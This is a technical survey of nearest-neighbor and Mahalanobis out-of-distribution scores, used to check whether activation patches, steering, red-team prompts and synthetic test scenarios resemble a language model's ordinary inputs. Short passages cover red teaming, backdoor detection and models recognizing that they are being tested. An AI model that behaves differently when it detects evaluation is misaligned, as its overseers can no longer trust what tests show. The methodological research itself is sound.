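# Nearest-neighbor out-of-distribution scores as a realism check on model interventions, red-team inputs and synthetic evaluations

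## Why artificial states and inputs need a realism check

A nearest-neighbor out-of-distribution score measures how far a data point lies from the most similar members of a stored collection of ordinary examples. "Out of distribution" means unlikely to have come from a stated source, such as a chatbot's conversations with its users. People who study AI models get much of their evidence from conditions they set up themselves. They overwrite numbers inside a model while it runs, write prompts designed to make it fail, and use other models to generate test scenarios. The results are evidence about the model's ordinary behavior only if these conditions resemble ones it would ordinarily encounter. The score is one proposed way to check that resemblance.

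### Activations and what researchers do to them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan et al., *PatchLens*, 2026). The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another. A layer can use the vectors at earlier token positions but not later ones. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activation at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the model does one for each token it generates.

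An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a forward pass. The intervention site is the layer and token position where the change happens. Four kinds of intervention are common in the literature.

Patching replaces a model's activations with values saved from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the new answer in that context.

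Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior in a chosen way. Researchers usually obtain the vector by averaging activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The experimenter chooses how strongly to steer, and at some combinations of strength and layer, one of the paper's models, Qwen3-32B, returned nothing.

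Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, is a more selective kind of patching. Models often spread a piece of information over many entries of an activation, so copying single entries misses it. DAS learns an invertible matrix $W$ that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, swaps a few of those coordinates, and converts back:

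$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,W h_{\text{target}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Here $h_{\text{target}}$ is the activation being patched, $h_{\text{source}}$ comes from the other run, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that picks the coordinates to swap. Gradient descent adjusts $W$, with the model frozen, until the swap produces the answer the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The objective has no term that favors natural-looking patched activations.

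A sparse autoencoder is a separate, trained network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe an encoder that computes feature strengths $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training balances the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ against a penalty on using many features, so $\hat{x}$ never quite matches $x$. Putting $\hat{x}$ back into the model is therefore already an intervention, even if the researcher changes no features.

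### The inference that all three uses share

The Eiffel Tower experiment is interesting because it suggests that the model stores the landmark's location at that layer and position in runs without any intervention. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the realism of intervened states a fundamental assumption of this kind of work that researchers often leave untested. It points to patching experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15.

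Behavioral tests similarly assume that behavior under test is informative about behavior in deployment, a requirement Heidari and colleagues state for benchmarks in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, often with inputs tailored to bring out its worst behavior. Suppose a developer runs the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public benchmark, sees no harmful answer, and concludes that the model is safe to release. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this conclusion requires enough trials to separate signal from noise, test inputs that represent the inputs of deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts tried. At a harm rate of one in a hundred, 299 prompts keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model below five percent.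 But if the prompts are unlike anything users write, adding a thousand more of the same kind doesn't make them more representative.

Synthetic evaluation data (test prompts or scenarios generated by a model or a template) raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 acts as the red-teaming agent and also simulates the ecosystem of 30 services and 914 tools in which the scenarios play out. The method generates 250 candidate scenarios for each AI agent under test and reports the fraction that end in confirmed harm. Because both the scenarios and the ecosystem are invented, the experiment does not establish how often agents would cause harm when working on real accounts.

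Some conclusions don't need a realism check. Red teaming often provides what *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes as an existence proof, in which a single harmful answer shows that the model can produce one, however odd the prompt. The prompt's resemblance to ordinary use matters when the claim is about how often the model gives harmful answers, or why.

### The worry in earlier explainability research

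Researchers met this problem well before they began patching language models. In the 2010s, many tried to rank an image's pixels by their importance to a classifier's decision. They often checked a ranking by deleting the top pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that images with missing pixels come from a different distribution than the classifier's training images, so accuracy might fall because the images are unfamiliar rather than because information was lost.

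In their experiments, a standard ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed because it had no experience with such pictures.

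Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a general test, ROAR (remove and retrain). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it one of the more defensible checks on an explanation, though it takes a lot of compute. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that it has a persistent bias related to blurriness.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, shared this worry but rejected the argument for it. They wrote that for one particular trained model, there is no ambiguity about why its confidence fell, because replacing the features changed the prediction. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model. They argued instead from a small example, in which a classifier has learned the sentiment of single words and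 its decisions are explained by replacing the word with a special MASK token. Every altered input is then the same lone MASK, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output for that input depends on accidents such as the random starting weights, so an explanation based on it reflects those accidents, while readers expect it to show what the model learned.

Their remedy was to include such altered inputs in training. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and improved robustness to the alterations by as much as 22.9 points. Both this remedy and ROAR work by training a model differently, so they are little help to someone who wants to understand a finished language model as it stands. Retraining the model for every experiment would also be too expensive. The remaining option is to check whether the artificial state or input is realistic.

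### Four meanings of "realistic"

The word covers at least four different properties, and an artificial condition can have one without the others.

One kind of realism is reachability, meaning that some prompt could produce the state. Red-team inputs are prompts, so the states they produce are reachable, but steered activations almost never are. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Prompts are finite strings over a finite vocabulary, so the activations they produce form a countable set of points in a continuous space, and with probability one a steered activation matches none of them. This holds for the usual difference-of-averages vectors too. Even if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token position, the activation at the next position almost surely won't match. In tests on three small models, an algorithm that recovers prompts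 from natural activations failed on steered ones at the first token.

Exact reachability is too strict to be of much use as a realism check, though. The proof does not depend on how far the intervention moves the activation, so an activation very close to a natural one fails just as a distant one does. Mishra and colleagues leave activations that are nearly reachable to future work. In patching, a whole activation copied from another run is reachable on its own, because a prompt produced it, but the activations around it came from a different prompt, and perhaps no single prompt produces the combination.

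A state or input is more typical the more often a stated distribution yields others like it. A prompt of random characters produces activations that are reachable but far from typical of ordinary use. The distribution has to be named because the result depends on it. Grant and colleagues compare an activation that should now represent class A with natural activations of class A, so an ordinary class B activation would count as divergent. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes a simple check based on activation length. Its edits left activations at 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, while the length ratios between natural activations mostly ran from 0.90 to 1.11. Edits at a neighboring control position caused similar drift but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, which counts against general disruption as the explanation. Length is still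 a crude measure, since two vectors of equal length can point in quite different directions.

A third property is that the model processes the state in its usual way. Grant and colleagues describe hidden pathways, which are computations that are inactive on natural inputs but become active and affect behavior under an intervention. For example, a patched model might answer "Paris" through a computation it never uses on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it leaves a given claim about the model intact, and pernicious if it undermines that claim.

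The last property, which applies mostly to prompts and scenarios, is that the model does not treat the situation as a test. Models can often recognize tests, and this can change their behavior, although *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites work that found small effects at most. A scenario might match real requests in topic, length and wording but still be recognizable as a test because of one implausible detail.

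A nearest-neighbor score directly measures only typicality. How much we can infer from it about reachability, mechanism or recognition is an open empirical question, and the rest of the discussion depends on the answer.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Researchers usually judge how well a score separates artificial cases from natural ones by the share of artificial cases flagged and the false-positive rate, which is the share of natural cases wrongly flagged. Suppose a distance score gives four natural activations the values 2, 3, 5 and 6, and three steered activations the values 4, 7 and 9. A detector that flags everything above 5.5 catches two of the three steered activations and wrongly flags one of the four natural ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all three steered activations but raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

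AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random steered activation scores higher than a random natural one, and it does not depend on a threshold. The example has twelve possible pairs. The steered activation at 4 scores higher than two natural ones, and those at 7 and 9 score higher than all four, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank natural activations above steered ones.

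In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models sorted transcripts into tests and real use, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. A detector in that range correctly ranks most pairs of a test and a real transcript, but we can't tell from AUROC alone how many real transcripts it would flag at a given threshold.

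## How a nearest-neighbor score is computed

The standard method comes from image recognition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to detect pictures that show none of the kinds of object in a classifier's training data. The method uses the vector that the classifier computes from each picture just before it picks a label. The vectors don't have to come from pictures, so researchers can also apply the method to a language model's activations.

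### From stored vectors to a score

The procedure starts by running natural examples through the model and storing the vector that each one produces. The stored vectors form the reference set, for which Sun and colleagues used the classifier's training images. They then divided every vector by its own length, which leaves vectors of length one that differ only in direction. The vector under test, called the query, is scaled in the same way. Its score is the distance to the $k$-th closest member of the reference set:

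$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

Here $h$ is the query vector as the model computed it, $z$ is $h$ scaled to length one, and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest neighbor of $z$. A query counts as out of distribution if $r_k$ exceeds a threshold. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of natural examples scored at or below it, which required no out-of-distribution examples. Setting a threshold this way requires more care with activations.

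Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the reference set holds five vectors of length one, pointing at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. Two such vectors separated by an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. Let $k$ be 2. A query at 25 degrees has its two closest neighbors at 20 and 30 degrees, each 5 degrees away, so its score is $2\sin(2.5°)$, or 0.087. A query at 90 degrees has its second-closest neighbor at 30 degrees, which is 60 degrees away, so its score is 1.0. No score can exceed 2, the distance between vectors that point in opposite directions.

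With $k=1$, a single outlier in the reference set can make an unusual query look ordinary. A larger $k$ requires several natural examples nearby, but it also penalizes rare kinds of natural examples, which may have only a few close neighbors. The right value depends on the size of the reference set. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small pictures in ten classes. For the much larger ImageNet they chose 1,000. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors, the best value fell to 10 and accuracy barely changed. *MahaVar* (2026) also stores 1% of the training vectors and uses $k=3$ for ImageNet. It uses cosine distance, which ranks unit-length vectors in the same order as straight-line distance.

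The justification for the score is that it estimates density, meaning how thickly natural examples are packed around the query. Imagine a ball centered on the query that grows until it contains $k$ of the $n$ reference vectors. It then holds a fraction $k/n$ of the natural data, and its radius is $r_k$. Dividing the fraction by the ball's volume gives the estimate

$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

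where $m$ is the number of coordinates and $c$ is a constant. The exponent is $m-1$ because vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere. In the two-coordinate example the surface is a circle and $c$ is about 2, so the estimated density is about 2.3 at 25 degrees and 0.2 at 90 degrees. A larger distance always means a lower estimate, so a threshold on distance is also a threshold on density. The queries that pass make up what statisticians call a level set, the region where the estimated density is above a chosen level.

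Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this rule makes the same decisions as the best possible classifier working from the estimated densities. One assumption is that out-of-distribution data are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region, which is reasonable when nothing is known about what unusual images will turn up. This assumption fits interventions less well, because a patched or steered activation starts as a natural one and moves in a direction the experimenter chose. The density estimate approaches the true density only as $k$ grows while $k/n$ shrinks toward zero, and it converges slowly when vectors have thousands of coordinates.

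### What scaling to length one does

Multiplying the 25-degree query by 10 doesn't change its direction, so its normalized score is still 0.087. Without the scaling step, the distance to its second-closest neighbor rises to about 9, while the 90-degree query, at length one, still scores 1.0. The unnormalized distance therefore ranks an overlong vector in a familiar direction as much stranger than a vector in a direction with no natural examples.

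On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that scaling the vectors cut the share of foreign images that passed as natural by 61 percentage points. Without scaling, almost every foreign image passed. Natural images tended to produce longer vectors than foreign ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is small, so many natural images looked isolated.

Steering usually changes direction and length together. If we add a steering vector of length 1 pointing at 90 degrees to the activation pointing at 25 degrees, the sum points at 57.5 degrees and has length 1.7. Its normalized score is 0.48, and its unnormalized distance is 0.92. If the steering vector is ten times as long, the sum points at 85 degrees and has length 10.5. The unnormalized distance grows more than tenfold, to 9.9, but the normalized score rises only to 0.92. The normalized score stays below 1.0 however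 strong the steering is, because the direction of the sum can't go past 90 degrees. The normalized score is therefore a poor way to tell strong steering from absurdly strong steering, and it doesn't change at all if the steering vector points the same way as the activation.

Whether this is a defect depends on how the model uses length. Most current language models rescale an activation before each layer's computations, so direction matters more than length. But they add each layer's output to the unscaled activation, so a steered activation that is ten times too long will outweigh the contributions of later layers, even if its direction is ordinary. A researcher who relies on the normalized score should also report lengths, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* did for its edits.

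### Other ways to measure distance from natural data

The main alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the average natural vector, relative to how much natural vectors vary in that direction:

$$d^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the reference vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they spread in each direction. If natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one coordinate and 1 along another, and the two are uncorrelated, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 0.5 along the wide coordinate and 5 along the narrow one. A nearest-neighbor score has no built-in correction for these differences in spread.

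The formula fits data that form a single bell-shaped cloud. For image classifiers, researchers normally compute one mean per class and take the distance to the closest one, which assumes that every class has a cloud of the same shape. If natural activations form two separate clusters and the user fits only one mean, that mean falls in the empty space between them, and an activation there gets the best possible score, although a nearest-neighbor score would flag it.

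*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) checked these assumptions on image models and found that vector lengths varied much more than they would in a bell-shaped cloud. In one model, SwinV2, long vectors got large distances whether or not the image was natural, while foreign images with short vectors, including some simple synthetic noise, passed as natural. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of noise and counted a kind as a failure if at least 10% of its images passed as natural. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 kinds, but on none when they first divided every vector by its length.

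The two detectors also need different amounts of memory and time. A Mahalanobis detector stores one mean (or one per class) and one matrix. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, at four bytes per number, the matrix takes about 67 megabytes. The detector also needs more reference vectors than coordinates, since otherwise the matrix has no inverse. A nearest-neighbor detector stores all the reference vectors, and a million of them take about 16 gigabytes for each layer. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes this as the method's practical limitation, because the stored vectors cannot be reduced to a summary of fixed size. Searching them is fast, however. Sun and colleagues needed 10 milliseconds per image for the nearest-neighbor method with the full ImageNet reference set and 36 for the Mahalanobis distance.

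Grant and colleagues also measured intervened activations with three scores that depend on the local shape of the natural data. One is the local-PCA distance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a group of points varies most. For each reference vector $x_i$, the method takes its nearest neighbors and keeps the directions that account for at least 95% of their variance. These directions define a flat patch through $x_i$, and the score is the query's distance to the closest patch:

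$$D_{\text{PCA}}(v) = \min_i \big\lVert (I - P_i)(v - x_i) \big\rVert_2$$

where $v$ is the query and $P_i$ projects onto the patch at $x_i$. The score assumes that natural activations lie near a smooth surface that looks flat from close up. It is sensitive to departures from the surface. But the patches extend without limit, so a query that has moved along one of them, far beyond any natural example, can still score close to zero. The method also has to run a separate PCA for every reference vector.

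Local linear reconstruction error starts from the query's own $k$ nearest neighbors and asks how well a weighted sum of them can reproduce it:

$$D_{\text{LLR}}(v) = \min_{w} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j x_j \Big\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

In the five-vector example with $k=2$, the error is 0.004 for the query at 25 degrees and 0.42 for the one at 90 degrees. Grant and colleagues call the weighted sum a convex combination, which would place it between the neighbors, but their constraint allows negative weights. If the neighbors are at 1 and 2 on a line and the query is at 10, weights of −8 and 9 reproduce it exactly. Like local PCA, the score can therefore be low even when the query is far from its neighbors. It takes less compute than local PCA because each query needs only a neighbor search and the solution of a small system of equations.

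A kernel density estimate places a small bell-shaped bump on each reference vector and adds up their heights at the query:

$$\hat{p}(v) = \frac{1}{n b^D} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - x_i \rVert_2^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

up to a constant factor, where $D$ is the number of coordinates and $b$ is the width of the bumps. The score is $-\log \hat{p}(v)$. Like the nearest-neighbor score it estimates density, but it fixes the width and lets the number of nearby examples vary, while the nearest-neighbor method fixes the number and lets the radius vary. One width has to suit crowded and sparse regions alike, and every reference vector enters the sum for every query.

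None of these three formulas scales vectors to length one, so a change in length alone can raise all three scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe the same problem with a simpler score that fits one PCA to all the natural data. The PCA error depends on both the vector's direction and its length, and dividing the error by the length improves the score.

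### How the scores compare on images and text

Image researchers usually treat natural images as the positive class, so their false-positive rate is the share of foreign images that pass as natural at the threshold where 95% of natural images pass. "Miss rate" is a less confusing name, because the rate measures missed foreign images, not false alarms.

Sun and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on five collections of out-of-distribution images. The average miss rate was 29.15% for the nearest-neighbor score and 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance had the lower miss rate on three of the five collections but missed 68% and 84% of the images in the other two.

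Sun and colleagues also reported that nearest-neighbor distances did not work well on a standard classifier's unmodified vectors. They attributed their success to scaling the vectors and to arranging them compactly through contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. Contrastive training lowered the nearest-neighbor miss rate on CIFAR-10 to 11.07%. On ImageNet, the contrastively trained model had a miss rate of 38.47%, which was 24.77 points below that of a Mahalanobis method on the same model. An ordinary ImageNet classifier had a nearest-neighbor miss rate of 54.68%, barely better than the 56.48% of ODIN, an older method that uses only the classifier's output. Because contrastive training requires retraining the model, the results for ordinary classifiers are more relevant to finished language models.

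Müller and Hein later found the reverse ranking when they compared detectors on 44 ImageNet models, using five collections of foreign images. On average, nearest neighbors missed 48.9% of the foreign images, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed 42.5%, and the Mahalanobis distance on vectors normalized to equal length missed 34.9%. The normalized version beat nearest neighbors on all 44 models. One of them was a contrastively trained ResNet-50, the same architecture that Sun and colleagues used for ImageNet. On that model, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5% of foreign images, nearest neighbors missed 47.0%, and the normalized Mahalanobis distance missed 44.5%. Most of the ordinary version's disadvantage there came from differences in vector length, which the nearest-neighbor method already corrected for.

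The scores rank in the same order on a harder test. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 pictures that have an ImageNet label by mistake and show something outside its thousand classes. These pictures look a lot like natural ones, as the more careful interventions presumably do. Across eight models, the nearest-neighbor score missed between 75% and 92% of them. It did worse than normalized Mahalanobis on all eight models and worse than ordinary Mahalanobis on seven. Even the best of the 21 detectors missed 64% on its best model.

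The ranking is less clear for text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect texts from other sources, such as Reddit posts and CNN articles, using a model trained to summarize BBC news. With vectors computed from the input text, nearest neighbors had an average AUROC of 80.4% and Mahalanobis 88.4%. With vectors computed while the model wrote its summary, nearest neighbors were slightly ahead, at 88.5% against 86.0%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that the best detector depended mainly on the features a model had learned. They did not test the plain nearest-neighbor score, but NNGuide, a hybrid that weights a classifier's confidence by similarity to natural neighbors, was often among the best on a convolutional network, while other methods led on a vision transformer.

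None of these comparisons includes patched or steered activations, so they don't show which score is best for interventions. But given their results, accuracy is no longer a reason to prefer nearest neighbors by default. The method still has the advantages of assuming little about the shape of the data and identifying natural examples that a researcher can read and compare with the artificial one. Computing a normalized Mahalanobis distance from the same stored vectors adds little work.

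### Choices that language models add

An image classifier gives one vector per picture, but a language model gives one per layer and token position, so the score requires choosing a location. The obvious choice is the intervention site, with a reference set from the same layer and from comparable positions, such as the last token of a city's name. Activations from other positions, such as a comma, may be natural but still the wrong comparison.

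For some interventions, the score at the site itself is uninformative. If a researcher patches in a whole activation from another natural run, and that run is in the reference set, the distance to the nearest neighbor is zero. Any mismatch between the activation and its new surroundings can show up only at later layers. The most informative layer also varies between models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and found the strongest signal in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2, so its method monitors all layers. *LPDS* (2026), which scores a model's answers to variations of reasoning problems, uses a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, chosen from initial experiments.

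Scoring a whole red-team prompt or test scenario requires reducing its many activations to one vector or one number. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared three ways of doing this for Mahalanobis scores, using a guard model, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to label text safe or unsafe. Using only the last token's activation caught 44.8% of bad cases, averaged over eight categories, compared with 40.6% for taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens and 39.3% for averaging the tokens. The last token's advantage may not carry over to other models, because the guard model was trained to separate safe from unsafe text at that position. With the original Gemma model, the last token caught 39.4%.

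Averaging can hide an anomaly completely. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, every natural text has one token near the point (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every foreign text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them. Averaging also dilutes local changes, so an edit that moves one activation by a distance of 10 moves the average over 200 tokens by only 0.05. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the plain average with learned weights that emphasize the informative tokens. This raised the average AUROC on input texts to 98.9%, from 88.4% with the Mahalanobis distance.

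A few coordinates of a language model's activations are often far larger than the rest and can dominate the distance. If one of 4,096 coordinates equals 300 in every activation and the others are around 1 in size, two activations with nothing else in common will be about 0.3 apart after scaling to length one, compared with about 1.4 without the shared coordinate. Nearly all activations then look close to each other, and an intervention on the remaining coordinates hardly changes the score.

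Subtracting the average natural activation before scaling removes the influence of a coordinate that is large but nearly constant. If a large coordinate varies widely, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation keeps it from dominating the distance. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* does both and reports that the clearest anomalies appear in directions where natural inputs vary little. Sun and colleagues lowered the ImageNet miss rate from 38.47% to 26.45% by clipping large values in their image vectors. Clipping is riskier for interventions because it could hide a large value that the intervention produced.

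Scoring each position separately avoids diluting the effect of an unusual token through averaging. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects failures in models that control robots, computes a Mahalanobis distance for every token position and keeps the largest. The same rule would work with nearest-neighbor distances, but a longer text is more likely to contain an unusual token, so the natural texts used for comparison should be similar in length to the text being scored.

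## Where distance scores mislead

A distance score can pass a state that natural inputs would never produce, or flag a natural state that is rare. These errors come mostly from the geometry of the vectors, so they affect patched activations, red-team prompts and synthetic scenarios alike.

### Features that leave out the difference

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest criticism of these methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that an input from a different source need not have unusual features, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. In one experiment, they trained a small network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with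 the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, little better than guessing. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that nearest-neighbor scores are also nearly the same for natural and foreign inputs when the inputs differ mainly in ways the features don't encode.

Missing information explains only part of the errors. Li and colleagues measured that part by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features of both natural and foreign images. They treated whatever it couldn't separate as irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, this error stayed above 5% even for the largest model they tried. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since a linear oracle is limited to flat boundaries and a nearest-neighbor score can follow curved ones.

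Much of the remaining error came from directions that don't distinguish natural features from foreign ones. Li and colleagues ran PCA on both kinds of features together and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the best-performing number of leading components. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But choosing that number requires foreign examples, and the choice doesn't transfer to other kinds of foreign input. The 32 components that helped one model detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

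*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) explains mathematically why a distance score can miss a shift that a classifier detects. Suppose natural and foreign data are both Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and their means differ by $\Delta$. For a given $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance's success then depends only on the length of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta$, the shift in units of natural spread, and not on its direction. A supervised classifier trained on both kinds of data can use the one direction that separates them.

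Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies and found none of them sufficient:

- Combining feature distances with the classifier's confidence brought no consistent gain.
- Training the classifier to be unsure about a sample of foreign images improved detection on most test sets, but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for foreign images similar to those in training. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognized bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
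- Bayesian methods, which measure a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, got worse at detection with more natural data, because the model became surer of its parameters.
- Larger models and broader pretraining did help, but slowly.

A more accurate density estimate doesn't necessarily help either. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the natural covariance matrix with a trivial one, the estimate fit natural data worse while detection steadily improved. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

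$$\frac{P(\text{foreign}\mid x)}{P(\text{natural}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{foreign})}{p(x\mid\text{natural})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{foreign})}{P(\text{natural})}$$

A density estimate gives only the denominator of the first fraction on the right. Thresholding that estimate is optimal if the numerator is constant, which Sun and colleagues assumed for their nearest-neighbor rule. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the ratio is the principled test. Researchers can estimate this ratio for interventions because they can generate as many intervened activations as they need. A classifier trained to separate these from natural activations is equivalent to Li and colleagues' oracle, but it will detect any difference, including harmless ones.

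Li and colleagues have drawn few published responses. Balachandran calls their argument complementary to his own finding that one benchmark's poor scores came from a correctable mistake in its construction. Some parts of their argument also apply to realism checks better than others. Their main objection is that being atypical differs from coming from a different source, but someone checking a patched activation wants to know whether it is atypical. Language models also learn far more distinctions than a three-class image classifier does. Irrelevant directions remain a problem, however. A hidden pathway might respond to one direction among thousands, and a general-purpose distance gives that direction no special weight. Researchers can test for this failure by planting such a pathway in a model.

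### Distances in thousands of dimensions

Suppose activations have $d$ independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution. The difference between two activations in any one coordinate has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up the coordinates gives a squared distance with mean $2d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$. For large $d$, we can convert a small change in squared distance to a change in distance by dividing it by twice the distance:

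$$\lVert x-y\rVert \approx \sqrt{2d}\;\pm\;\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2\sqrt{2d}}=\sqrt{2d}\;\pm\;1$$

The typical distance between two activations grows with the number of coordinates, but the spread of those distances stays at about 1. With 4,096 coordinates, two activations are typically about 90.5 apart, and even the closest of 100,000 reference vectors is about 87 away.

Adding 5 to one coordinate of an activation shifts that coordinate by five standard deviations, far outside its natural range. The squared distance to a reference vector rises by 25 on average, so the distance rises by $25/(2\times 90.5)$, or about 0.14, which is a seventh of its ordinary spread. The Mahalanobis distance detects the change only slightly better, with an AUROC of about 0.58. A nearest-neighbor score on vectors scaled to length one has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because all directions, including the altered activation's,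 are equally common in these data. Someone who knew which coordinate to check could separate altered from natural activations with an AUROC of 0.9998.

*GEODE* (2026), a method for training image detectors, includes a related result about synthetic outliers that are as long as natural features and lie in directions the classifier ignores. In high dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, and two vectors of length $r$ at right angles are $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart. The outliers' distances to natural features therefore all cluster around $\sqrt{2}\,r$, which removes the variation that a nearest-neighbor score relies on.

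Real activations are less extreme, because their coordinates are correlated and most of the variation lies in far fewer directions. If natural activations varied equally in only 50 directions, the typical distance would be 10 and the spread still about 1. The same five-standard-deviation move along one of those directions would raise a typical distance to about 11.2, a shift larger than the spread. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, found that in image embeddings with 768 coordinates, an ImageNet picture's offset from its class average was distributed over the equivalent of about 35 directions.

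*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) reports distances between the last-token activations of 50,000 text fragments in five language models, each with roughly seven billion parameters. In every model there was a gap between zero and the smallest distances, as concentration predicts, but the distances varied more than distances between points with independent normal coordinates. In one of the models, Pythia, all distances between fragments from a collection of books were above 15, and only two were below 20.

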